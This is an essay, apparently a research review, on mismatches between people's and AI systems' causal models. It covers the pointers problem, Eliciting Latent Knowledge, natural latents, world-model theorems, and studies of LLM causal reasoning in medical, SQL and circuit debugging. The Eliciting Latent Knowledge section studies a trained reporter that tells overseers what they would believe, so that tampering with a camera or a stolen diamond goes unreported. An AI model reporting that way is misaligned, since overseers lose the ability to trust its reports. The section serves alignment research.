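The example fits a causal mismatch if the customer believed that asking for the rent to be paid would lead to a scheduled card payment. But the customer may have just forgotten to mention the card, as Sikes and Sreedharan allow. The definition covers both explanations because D^H doesn't appear in it. It is also very broad, because one bad sequence of actions makes a request misaligned even if the system would never choose that sequence. Almost any request that leaves something unsaid will therefore qualify. The definition of a misspecified reward is narrower, since it counts only policies that are optimal for the agent.

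Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the customer whether that is all they need is bound to fail, because people leave out some things through forgetfulness and others because of what they believe about the task. Someone who orders a cup of tea won't think to specify that it should contain water, because they can't imagine tea made without it.

They suggest asking for a plan instead. In their example, a household robot is about to make tea with the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The person describes the plan they would expect the robot to follow: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders. But it can work out what state the plan would reach in the person's model, and that state must contain everything in G*, including the good leaves. The state also contains irrelevant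 facts, such as the position of the ladder, so the robot still has to find out which facts matter. Sikes and Sreedharan have since tried language models on this task.

The person at the subscription company would also reveal more by stating a plan. "Deliver the boxes on time" leaves out the real aim, but "pay for faster couriers, so that fewer boxes come late, so that fewer people cancel" includes both the aim and the causal belief that the system disputes.

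### When the system has no variable for the goal

In both frameworks, the human and the agent describe the world with the same states or facts, though the human's description may be coarser. But people often want things that neither party can observe directly. Suppose the person at the company wants loyal customers. Loyalty is a latent variable that the person infers from what customers do, and a system that forecasts cancellations from order dates may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

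*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty. Wentworth models a human as an ideal reasoner who has a causal diagram of the world and acts to maximise expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. Most variables in the diagram are latent (not directly observed), and human values depend on them. People want strangers they will never meet to be happy in fact, whatever the evidence suggests. But a latent variable belongs to someone's model and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do.

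An AI system trying to help such a person can either plan with the person's causal model and inherit the mistakes in it, or plan with its own model, in which the person's values may not be defined.

Asking people to judge the results doesn't solve this problem. If a system shows people pictures from different possible worlds, they will mark down the worlds where they notice mass graves, and the system may learn to prefer worlds where the killing goes unreported. If people rank the system's actions instead, they have to predict the effects using their own causal models, which may leave out relevant possibilities, as a premodern thinker's model might have left out genetic engineering.

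One answer to the dilemma is for the system to adopt the person's beliefs along with their values. To the person, a plan that looks good only under someone else's model isn't obviously a good plan. If the person would trust the system's model after seeing its record, a system that started from the person's beliefs would come to rely on that model too. The drawback is that the person's beliefs about couriers may be wrong. A more plausible version has the system use the beliefs the person would endorse on reflection. People have practice at this kind of reflection, since they regularly find out that something they cared about doesn't exist and decide what to care about instead. But it is hard to predict where someone's reflection would lead.

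A capable language model can use the word "loyal" as people do, but this doesn't show what its answer to "are our customers loyal?" is based on. The answer could draw on what the model uses to predict the customers' behaviour, or on what a person would say after looking at the same figures.

### Translating an answer or imitating one

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) address this last question in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage looks best to them. But the footage also looks good if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow,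 or it couldn't forecast the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the predictor and the person as two different Bayes nets, which are arrow diagrams with probabilities attached. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The hoped-for reporter, called the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and checks which of the person's values that location falls under.

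Training might produce a human simulator instead. This reporter takes the actions and the footage and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. People can supply reliable training answers only in situations they understand, where the translator and the simulator give the same answers. When a plan is too complicated for people to follow, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

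If the person asks why customers are leaving and the company's system blames late boxes, that answer might come from the system's own causal model, or it might only be the answer this person would have given.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of making training favour the translator, and find a counterexample to each.

- Penalise complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's net and the model of the person doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the simulator is simpler.
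- Penalise computing time. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But if reasoning in the person's net is fairly easy, the simulator may still be faster. They regard this counterexample as the least conclusive.
- Penalise waiting for the footage. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, before it has worked out what the camera will show. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and then decides whether to steal. What a person will believe is then settled before what is true.

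Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets like those in their setup. They argue that a training method ought to work in simple cases too, that real systems probably do something similar some of the time, and that messier reasoning would hardly make honest reporting easier to train. This is a good defence of using the simple case to reject methods, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often a real system would become a simulator, and they don't claim that it does.

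### When a concept carries over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one party can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in the other's model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X1 and X2, and both models assign the same probabilities to what they will observe. Each also has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between X1 and X2. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

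- Mediation: once its value is known, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- Redundancy: either X1 or X2 is enough on its own to work out its value.

Temperature is their standard example. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, we can find the temperature of the whole by measuring any one region. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the detailed state of one region by measuring a distant one.

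Their theorem is that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X1 and X2 each reveal it, so it is information they share. Everything they share passes through Bob's latent variable, so his must reveal hers too. Conversely, Bob can use X1 itself as his latent variable, since X1 gives no further information about X2 once X1 is known. X1 must then determine Alice's latent variable. Bob could equally have chosen X2, so X2 must determine it as well, which is redundancy. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

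The subscription company shows how demanding the theorem's conditions are. Let X1 be whether a customer's box was late and X2 whether the customer cancelled. The two models agree on these totals, but the system explains the connection by the season, while the person explains it by lateness alone, which corresponds to Bob choosing X1 in the proof. The season fails the redundancy condition badly. On the figures given earlier, uncertainty about whether a box went out in the holiday season is 0.88 bits. Learning whether the box was late reduces this to 0.47 bits, and learning whether the customer cancelled reduces it only to 0.86. The person happens to know about seasons anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the person may have no variable for the lapsing gifts behind the season's effect.

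Pooling the data helps with redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell do this with a biased die, treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, either of which gives a good estimate of the bias. With thousands of customers a month, either the share of late boxes or the share of cancellations would be enough to identify the season. But the guarantee fails again, this time because the two models no longer agree on what they will observe. The person's model predicts that 10% of customers cancel in a holiday month, and the system's predicts 13%.

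Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only what the parties expect to observe. Alice and Bob could have the same concept of temperature and still disagree about whether opening a valve would lower it.

Natural latent variables also don't always exist, and critics doubt that they cover the concepts that matter most. In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post, someone studying this work with some sympathy complains that it has too few worked examples and connects them to the mathematics too loosely. The examples are often gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and hardly ever friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubts that even "chair" is natural, since stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that a person can sit on them.

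Wentworth and Lorell base their optimism mostly on empirical evidence. Small children learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell add that a natural latent variable is the smallest one that explains a connection, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it.

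Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, accepts part of this. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says he expects an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent when they serve only to predict the natural world. For example, he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has thoughts about electrons. He expects the match to get worse as concepts have more to do with actions and what things can be used for.

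If he is right, this is a problem for many of the goals people set at work, because they are defined by the effects of actions. A customer "worth saving" is one who would stay if the company did something for them. The person would look for such customers among those whose boxes came late, while the system would look among those whose gift subscriptions are about to run out.

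## Whether generative models hold causal beliefs, and how these differ from people's

In the subscription company example, we assumed that the system has a causal model. A real language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and researchers dispute whether anything inside it corresponds to a belief such as "lapsing gifts cause cancellations". If nothing does, the recommendation to send renewal offers is just plausible text. The person could still disagree with it, but they couldn't find out what effect the system expects faster couriers to have, because it would have no settled expectation.

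### The case that there is no causal model

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that language models predict from data, whereas people reason from theories about causes. A language model learns which words tend to go together. When it makes a true claim, it does so because that claim appeared in its training text more often than the false one. People learn from far less data. By Felin and Holweg's estimates, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion, about 350,000 times as many. People can also believe something that existing data contradict and then run experiments to produce better data. The Wright brothers, for example, worked out that flight required solving lift, propulsion and steering, and chose their experiments accordingly.

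Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. The model would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because nearly all its texts put the Earth at the centre, and some of them predicted the planets' movements very accurately. It would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, since it couldn't test either view.

Felin and Holweg allow that future systems may reason as people do. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* is more skeptical. It argues that a language model generates an answer word by word from learned probabilities, without checking the answer against the world. According to the paper, more data and parameters make the text more fluent but don't change this process, and connecting the model to documents or tools makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". The paper cites experiments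 in which models did substantially worse when they had to reason about unseen or hypothetical causal relationships.

If this is right, the company's system might recommend renewal offers because articles about subscriptions often mention gifts. If more articles had mentioned couriers, it would have recommended couriers, regardless of what the company's customers were doing.

The Galileo example mainly illustrates the position of anyone who can't experiment, since an educated person who had only read the books of 1633 would probably have rejected Galileo too. A system that can run a pilot in one city and read the results is in a better position. Also, learning by predicting text doesn't determine what a network has to represent to predict well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game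 Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. However, an Othello board is much simpler than a company's customers.

Felin and Holweg's more serious evidence is that language models did much worse on familiar reasoning problems, such as the Monty Hall problem, after small changes to the wording. The models failed to cope with changed conditions, and the best opposing argument is about what coping with such changes requires.

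### The case that robust behaviour requires one

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another according to some causal diagram. The agent's payoff depends on its decision and on some of those variables. An experimenter intervenes on one or more variables and tells the agent what has changed, but the agent can't practise under the new conditions. They prove that if the agent always makes the best decision, whatever the intervention, one can reconstruct the diagram and its probabilities from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction covers every variable that influences the payoff, including those the agent doesn't observe.

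Their proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the subscription company's system bets on whether a customer will cancel and earns a point if it is right. With punctual delivery, the person's model gives a 4% chance of cancellation and the system's gives 6%. Both imply betting that the customer will stay, so a single bet can't show which model the system has. Now suppose the experimenter forces a cancellation with probability q and otherwise makes the box arrive on time. If x is the chance of cancellation with punctual delivery, the overall chance of cancellation is q + (1 − q)x, and the best bet changes when this passes one half. That happens at q = 0.479 if x is 0.04, and at q = 0.468 if x is 0.06. An observer can therefore work out x from the value of q at which the system changes its bet. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the other probabilities in the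 same way.

The agent doesn't need to be perfect. Its regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions under all such changes.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who has to judge patients' risks after moving to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so they need to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An AI system that did equally well after the same move would need to have learned this too.

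Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent moves between states by choosing actions and can pursue goals with up to n steps. Its failure rate δ is defined so that it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. The theorem is that, for n greater than 1,

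|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

To get the estimate, the observer has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as having an action succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates how often the action succeeds.

The bound is more useful for common events than for rare ones. If an agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 when P is 0.5. But it could still be off by nearly 0.05 when P is 0.06, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that an observer could tell 6% from 4%.

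Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, violating the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The exception is an agent that aims only at the next state, whose choices they prove may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses well.

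An agent that can achieve every goal may still not know how variables within the same step affect one another. The company's system could correctly predict next month's late boxes and cancellations after any action available to it without representing whether lateness causes cancellations. Its predictions would become unreliable if something else, such as a courier strike, changed the delays. The earlier theorem does require knowledge of this link, because its agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable.

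Both theorems are demanding because they require the agent to do well on every change or every goal in a large set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average, and allows it to choose at random. Suppose the agent must bet on one of two outcomes with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it picks the less likely outcome with probability w, its chance of success is 0.7 − 0.4w, which falls short of the best possible by a fraction of about 0.57w. If that shortfall is at most 10%, the agent picks the less likely outcome at most 17.5% of the time. With enough such bets, an observer can again estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices.

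If choosing an action in the model corresponds to intervening in the world, these are probabilities of what would happen after an intervention. But Nayebi also proves that these probabilities don't generally determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. In the person's model, 12% of customers would cancel if their boxes were late and 4% if they were on time. Of those who cancelled after a late box, between two-thirds and all would have stayed if it had been on time, depending on whether the same people would cancel in both cases. A person and a system could agree on the effect of every action and still give different answers to a customer who asks whether the company is to blame.

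### Whether language models meet the conditions

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires an agent to perform well under every intervention on the relevant variables, and nobody has shown that a language model does. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as betting on a cancellation. It doesn't cover paying for couriers, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

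Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that it can get from any state to any other. A company can't see why a customer left, can't always win that customer back, and can't count on customers' habits staying the same. Nayebi covers agents that see only part of the state, but his conclusion for them is weaker. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour, so doing well doesn't reveal the true probabilities. The agent only has to track the differences in its history that matter for the predictions it is tested on.

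*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the fact that general agents perform better on some tasks than others. It uses a separate set of goals for each transition between states to bound the error in the agent's model of that transition alone. This seems a better fit for language models, since one might predict very well what a piece of code will do but very poorly what a price rise will do. A single verdict on whether it "has a world model" would hide that difference.

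Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding a system for good performance doesn't guarantee that it can learn the causes. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, training on them can't identify the right one. The company's totals for late boxes and cancellations are data of this kind. Text contains more information about causes, since people write about experiments and their results, but it probably contains little about this company's customers.

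The theorems are also hard to use to explain disagreements, because they recover the true causal model or one close to it. If the person and the system both met the theorems' conditions, they would have little to disagree about, so a causal mismatch requires that at least one of them does not meet those conditions.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant closer to what is needed. It assumes that the agent pursues its goals nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. They add that their main theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. The variant works only if the agent's behaviour is highly consistent with a single model. Experiments can test whether a language model's answers are that consistent.

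### Explaining away

Most of the useful experiments use a collider, a diagram in which two independent causes share one effect (C1 → E ← C2). It is a good test because a reasoner who understands the diagram and one who relies on associations will give opposite answers to some questions.

Suppose a box comes back to the company's warehouse. The only possible causes are a wrong address, nobody being at home, or both. Each problem affects one delivery in five, independently of the other, and sends a box back half the time. If both occur, the box comes back three-quarters of the time, because either problem can independently cause the return.

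Before the company knows anything about the box, the chance that nobody was at home is 20%. Once the box comes back, the chance rises to 58%. If the company then finds that the address was right, the chance rises to 100%. If it finds that the address was wrong, the chance falls to 27%, because the wrong address already accounts for the return. This drop in the probability of one cause after another is found is called explaining away.

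Someone who reasons by association might get this backwards and think that a wrong address makes an absent customer more likely, because both go with returned boxes. The same habit can lead to a second mistake. If we don't know whether the box came back, learning that the address was wrong shouldn't change our estimate of the chance that nobody was home, because the two causes are independent. If someone does change their estimate, psychologists call it a Markov violation.

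### People and language models on the same problems

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 48 undergraduates whose answers Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann had published in 2017. The students and the models read short descriptions of colliders, in which two causes share an effect, from economics, sociology or meteorology. One said that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Other students read that the same factors had different effects, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each participant then answered 11 kinds of question, such as how likely, from 0 to 100, a society with low mobility and low urbanization is to have low interest in religion.

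Dettki and colleagues checked whether the answers followed the patterns that the diagram implies. They couldn't mark the answers right or wrong, because the descriptions gave no probabilities. They also fitted a small causal model to each set of answers, choosing the causal strengths and starting probabilities that brought its predictions closest to those answers.

| | Correlation with people's answers | Explaining away | Correlation with fitted causal model |
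|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Weak | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Stronger than people | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Strongest | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | None | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | None | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated one cause as evidence for the other even when the effect was present, as an associative reasoner would. They also violated the independence of the causes more than people did. Claude 3 Opus violated it the least.

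In the fitted models, the causal links were generally stronger for the language models than for the students, and roughly twice as strong for GPT-4o. The two links in a diagram also differed in strength by at least 0.45 for every language model, compared with 0.12 for the average student. Dettki and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models drew on what they had learned about economics, sociology and the weather, while the students reasoned mostly from the description. Some of the difference in how extreme the answers were may come from the method, since the students used a slider that started at 50 and the language models typed a number.

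In early 2026, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 language models. They changed three things about the problems, which gave eight conditions:

- Names: the variables either had their original names or random strings of ten characters.
- Distraction: the description either stood alone or had irrelevant sentences mixed into it.
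- Reasoning: the model either gave a number straight away or reasoned step by step first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

Naming variables with random strings tests the claim that language models only follow associations between words, because a model that had only learned what people write about cities and social mobility could not apply it to a variable called "u8jzPde0Ig". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, with strong explaining away and hardly any Markov violations. Smaller and older models were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied with the condition when it responded directly, but much less when it reasoned step by step first. Distraction generally weakened explaining away, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

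The models may well have learned the pattern of collider problems from textbooks, which contain many of them. But a pattern that a model can apply to variables with meaningless names is more than an association between particular words.

Most of the models explained away more strongly than people. Dettki and colleagues measured this by taking the judged probability of one cause when the effect was present and the other cause absent, then subtracting its probability when the effect and the other cause were both present. In the warehouse example this gives 1.00 − 0.27 = 0.73. The students explained away very little, scoring about 0.1. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) puts the human score at zero, and reports that 27 of 30 language models explained away and that 24 scored higher than people.

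### Whether people are worse or just more suspicious

It would be easy to conclude that the better language models reason about causes correctly and people don't. But the answers also depend on what a reasoner assumes about causes that nobody mentioned. In the formula that Dettki and colleagues fitted in 2026, b is the chance that the effect occurs when neither stated cause is present, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes:

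P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C1 (1 − m₂)^C2

The warehouse example set b at 0 and both strengths at 0.5. If unknown causes send back 30% of boxes, b is 0.3, and the chance that nobody was at home when a box comes back is 35% if the address was right and 24% if it was wrong. The difference is 0.11, close to what the students showed, even though the reasoning contains no mistake. A wrong address lowers the chance that nobody was at home by less when the box might have come back for some other reason.

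The fitted models support this reading to some extent. Dettki and colleagues subtracted b from the average strength of the causes to measure how far each reasoner treated the stated causes as the only ones. Most language models scored higher than people, who allowed more for causes that the description didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, which may account for part of the gap.

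That probably isn't the whole explanation. Earlier theoretical work found that people often explain away less than they should, and unknown causes of the effect wouldn't make the two stated causes depend on each other. People's Markov violations would be reasonable only if they suspected a hidden cause of both stated causes. Such a suspicion can be sensible, and the person at the subscription company should have suspected a hidden cause of both late boxes and cancellations.

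The difference matters when a person gives a system their own account of a problem. If the person writes that late boxes cause cancellations and asks what to do, a system that treats the stated causes as the only ones may reason correctly from that account and never mention gifts. A colleague who allowed for other causes would be more likely to ask what else happens in December. However, this example extrapolates from laboratory problems with three variables, and a system might bring up gifts from its general knowledge without prompting.

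### What collaboration needs

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, agree with Felin and Holweg that people usually generalise through causal inference, and statistical systems through correlation. But they hold that people and AI systems can work together effectively as long as their generalisations match, even if the processes that produce them differ. On this view, the person at the subscription company doesn't need to know whether the system believes anything.

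That standard is sensible only if the results include predictions about what would happen if someone acted. In the December voucher case, the person and the system made the same recommendation, but it would have stopped suiting both of them once the couriers improved.

The person needs the system's predictions about interventions to be consistent. If it predicts that punctual delivery would leave cancellations at 6%, it should give roughly the same figure when the person rewords the question or adds an irrelevant paragraph. It should also predict that a courier strike would not raise cancellations, since its model has no causal link from lateness to cancelling. A system this consistent has a causal model in the sense that matters for the task, and the person can find out where it differs from their own. If the figure changed with each rewording, there would be no particular disagreement to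 resolve.

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* tests how consistently people and language models reason by fitting a causal model to their answers to 10 of 11 kinds of question, then using it to predict their answers to the eleventh. The predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in people's answers and up to 99% for language models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the most consistent. The newest models in the 2026 comparison also belong to the Gemini 2.5 family. Newer systems have since overtaken that family, so the comparison's results for weaker models may already be out of date.

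However, all these experiments gave the participants the diagram, so they tested whether a language model can reason from a causal model that someone else wrote. The company needs to know what the system assumes when nobody gives it a causal model, and whether it keeps to those assumptions when the person argues with it.

The questions also covered only inferences from observations, not the results of actions. In a collider, the two sometimes have the same answer. The box is equally likely to come back whether someone sees that the address is wrong or deliberately writes a wrong one, because nothing in the diagram influences the address. But a returned box is evidence of a wrong address only if nobody ordered the courier to bring it back. A system could make perfect inferences from observations and still confuse observing something with making it happen.

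## How the mismatch appears in fault-finding and diagnosis

When a person and an AI system work together to find out why something went wrong, both have to name a cause, and somebody can often check later who was right. Fault-finding is therefore a good place to look for causal mismatches between real people and real systems.

To observe a mismatch, a study would need to give the person and the system the same facts and record which cause each suspects while they work together. If their facts differ, the system may be wrong only because nobody told it about a symptom. Several studies from 2026 meet some of these requirements, but none meets them all.

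### Lost information and rejected causes

The largest study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in one of ten written scenarios. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

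Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People working with the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. So about 26 percentage points of the drop in the success rate occurred before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 occurred between the conversation and the person's answer.

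Missing information explains much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 of the transcripts, and in 16 of them the person's opening message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as giving too much weight to an incidental mention of Saudi Arabia.

What people leave out may depend on their causal model, since they tend to report the symptoms they think are part of the problem. Someone who blames a headache on stress might not mention a stiff neck. Several participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which name one cause and leave little room for the AI to suggest another. Such questions may also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence.

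The second drop, in which the person left out a relevant condition that the model had named, seems to reflect uncertainty about which suggestion to believe more than disagreement based on a rival explanation. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models date from 2024, so the gap may be a different size now.

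A trial with clinicians comes closer to isolating disagreement, because they didn't have to describe the case to the model and so couldn't leave anything out. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France. The 53 in the AI group answered each case, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had already produced for it, and could then revise their answer.

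Clinicians who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Of the 178 answers where the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, clinicians corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

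Clinicians could list three diagnoses, so they could add GPT-5's suggestion without giving up their own favourite. Leaving it out suggests that they thought it implausible, though they may also have paid it little attention. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and cite interviews in which physicians filtered a chatbot's output through their existing reasoning. We would expect this from a causal mismatch, but the trial didn't record why anyone rejected a suggestion.

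The corrections may also overstate GPT-5's influence. Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Perhaps people who expected help put less effort into their first answer and would have corrected some of their mistakes anyway.

Earlier trials leave the same uncertainty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Poor prompts would mean that information was lost, while the other two explanations would be closer to a causal mismatch. According to the review, the trial tested none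 of these explanations.

How people and systems work together also affects the gap. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians scored 85% and 82% with two collaborative procedures and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

### Suspected faults in database queries

Programmers often tell a language model what they think is wrong, which makes their causal beliefs easier to see. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 people looking for faults in queries written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Half had used SQL for less than a year, and four had used it for more than six years. Each query ran without an error message but didn't meet its written requirements. Participants had up to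 20 minutes for each of four tasks, with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) for three and only a search engine for the other.

Sullivan and colleagues describe people's reasoning as movement among three states:

- Orienting: working out what the query should do and what it actually does.
- Fixing: looking for the fault and changing the query.
- Verifying: running the changed query or tracing its logic to see whether it meets the requirements.

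Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes orienting and 1.3 minutes each on fixing and verifying. Many moved back and forth between these activities. In eight attempts, participants began verifying before trying to fix anything, because ChatGPT had already proposed a repair. A person in that position has to judge the repair but may not have an idea of what caused the fault.

One participant's prompt shows how hard it can be to tell what someone thinks the fault is. The query was supposed to award customers a point for each unit of usage above 700 in a month, reset the balance to zero in any month below 700, and find the first month in which the balance exceeded 1,000. For a customer who uses 1,500, 600 and 1,000 units in successive months, the balance should be 800, 0 and 300. The faulty query gives 800, 800 and 1,100 because it keeps the old balance in the second month instead of resetting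 it.

The participant told ChatGPT that the query was "still counting bonus points" in months when the customer didn't reach 700 units. This diagnosis was right if it meant that the query kept the old points, but wrong if it meant that the query awarded new points for those months. The query already awarded none, so a repair based on the wrong diagnosis would have changed nothing. The participant also supplied the requirements, so ChatGPT could have found the real fault even if the diagnosis was wrong. The participant might then have received a working query but kept a false belief about the fault.

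We can't tell from the study how often this happened, because Sullivan and colleagues didn't compare participants' diagnoses of faults with ChatGPT's. They also treated diagnosis and repair as a single state, because participants didn't consistently talk about them separately. Participants who had ChatGPT finished 32 of 43 attempts, with a correct query in 23. When asked about their understanding, they gave 14 correct answers out of 24, but the queries and answers don't all come from the same attempts.

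GPT-5.4 alone repaired 90–100% of the queries when asked to debug them, so people with ChatGPT again did worse than the model. This was partly because some of them didn't want ChatGPT to solve the problem. Seven prompts told it not to give the answer, and one asked for "just a small hint". Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the requirements nor the database's column information, and only five included everything. One experienced participant withheld the requirements because they might "influence how it interprets the query".

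These omissions make ChatGPT's answers poor evidence of a causal mismatch. If it lacks the information that a bad month should wipe out a customer's points, it may treat a query that keeps them as correct. It and the person would then differ over what the query is for, even if both correctly interpreted what each line does.

### Suspected faults in circuits

In electronics, we can sometimes compare the causes that the person and the model each propose for a fault. In *Chat Debugging*, Hu and Ash (2026) studied undergraduates at Oklahoma State University who had 30 minutes to find and repair a circuit fault in a laboratory exam. Students could use a language model if they shared the conversation afterwards. They also filled in a worksheet on the circuit's symptoms, root causes and possible fixes. Hu and Ash analysed 17 conversations from two semesters in 2025.

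One student, Student A, had a transistor amplifier whose circuit didn't supply a suitable bias, the steady voltage a transistor needs to amplify properly. The student uploaded photographs and asked ChatGPT what was wrong. ChatGPT listed four possible causes: a misplaced resistor, a transistor the wrong way round, an input signal connected to the wrong leg, and missing bias resistors, which was the correct diagnosis.

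The student then asked where one of the transistor's legs was. ChatGPT identified it and said it seemed correctly connected. But the worksheet shows that the student kept suspecting the connections, and the 30 minutes ran out.

This is the closest example in the studies to a recorded causal mismatch, but it isn't a clear one. Three of ChatGPT's four suggestions concerned how the parts were placed or connected, and it listed them before the true cause. So the student may have got the suspicion from ChatGPT and kept it, rather than holding a different theory from the start.

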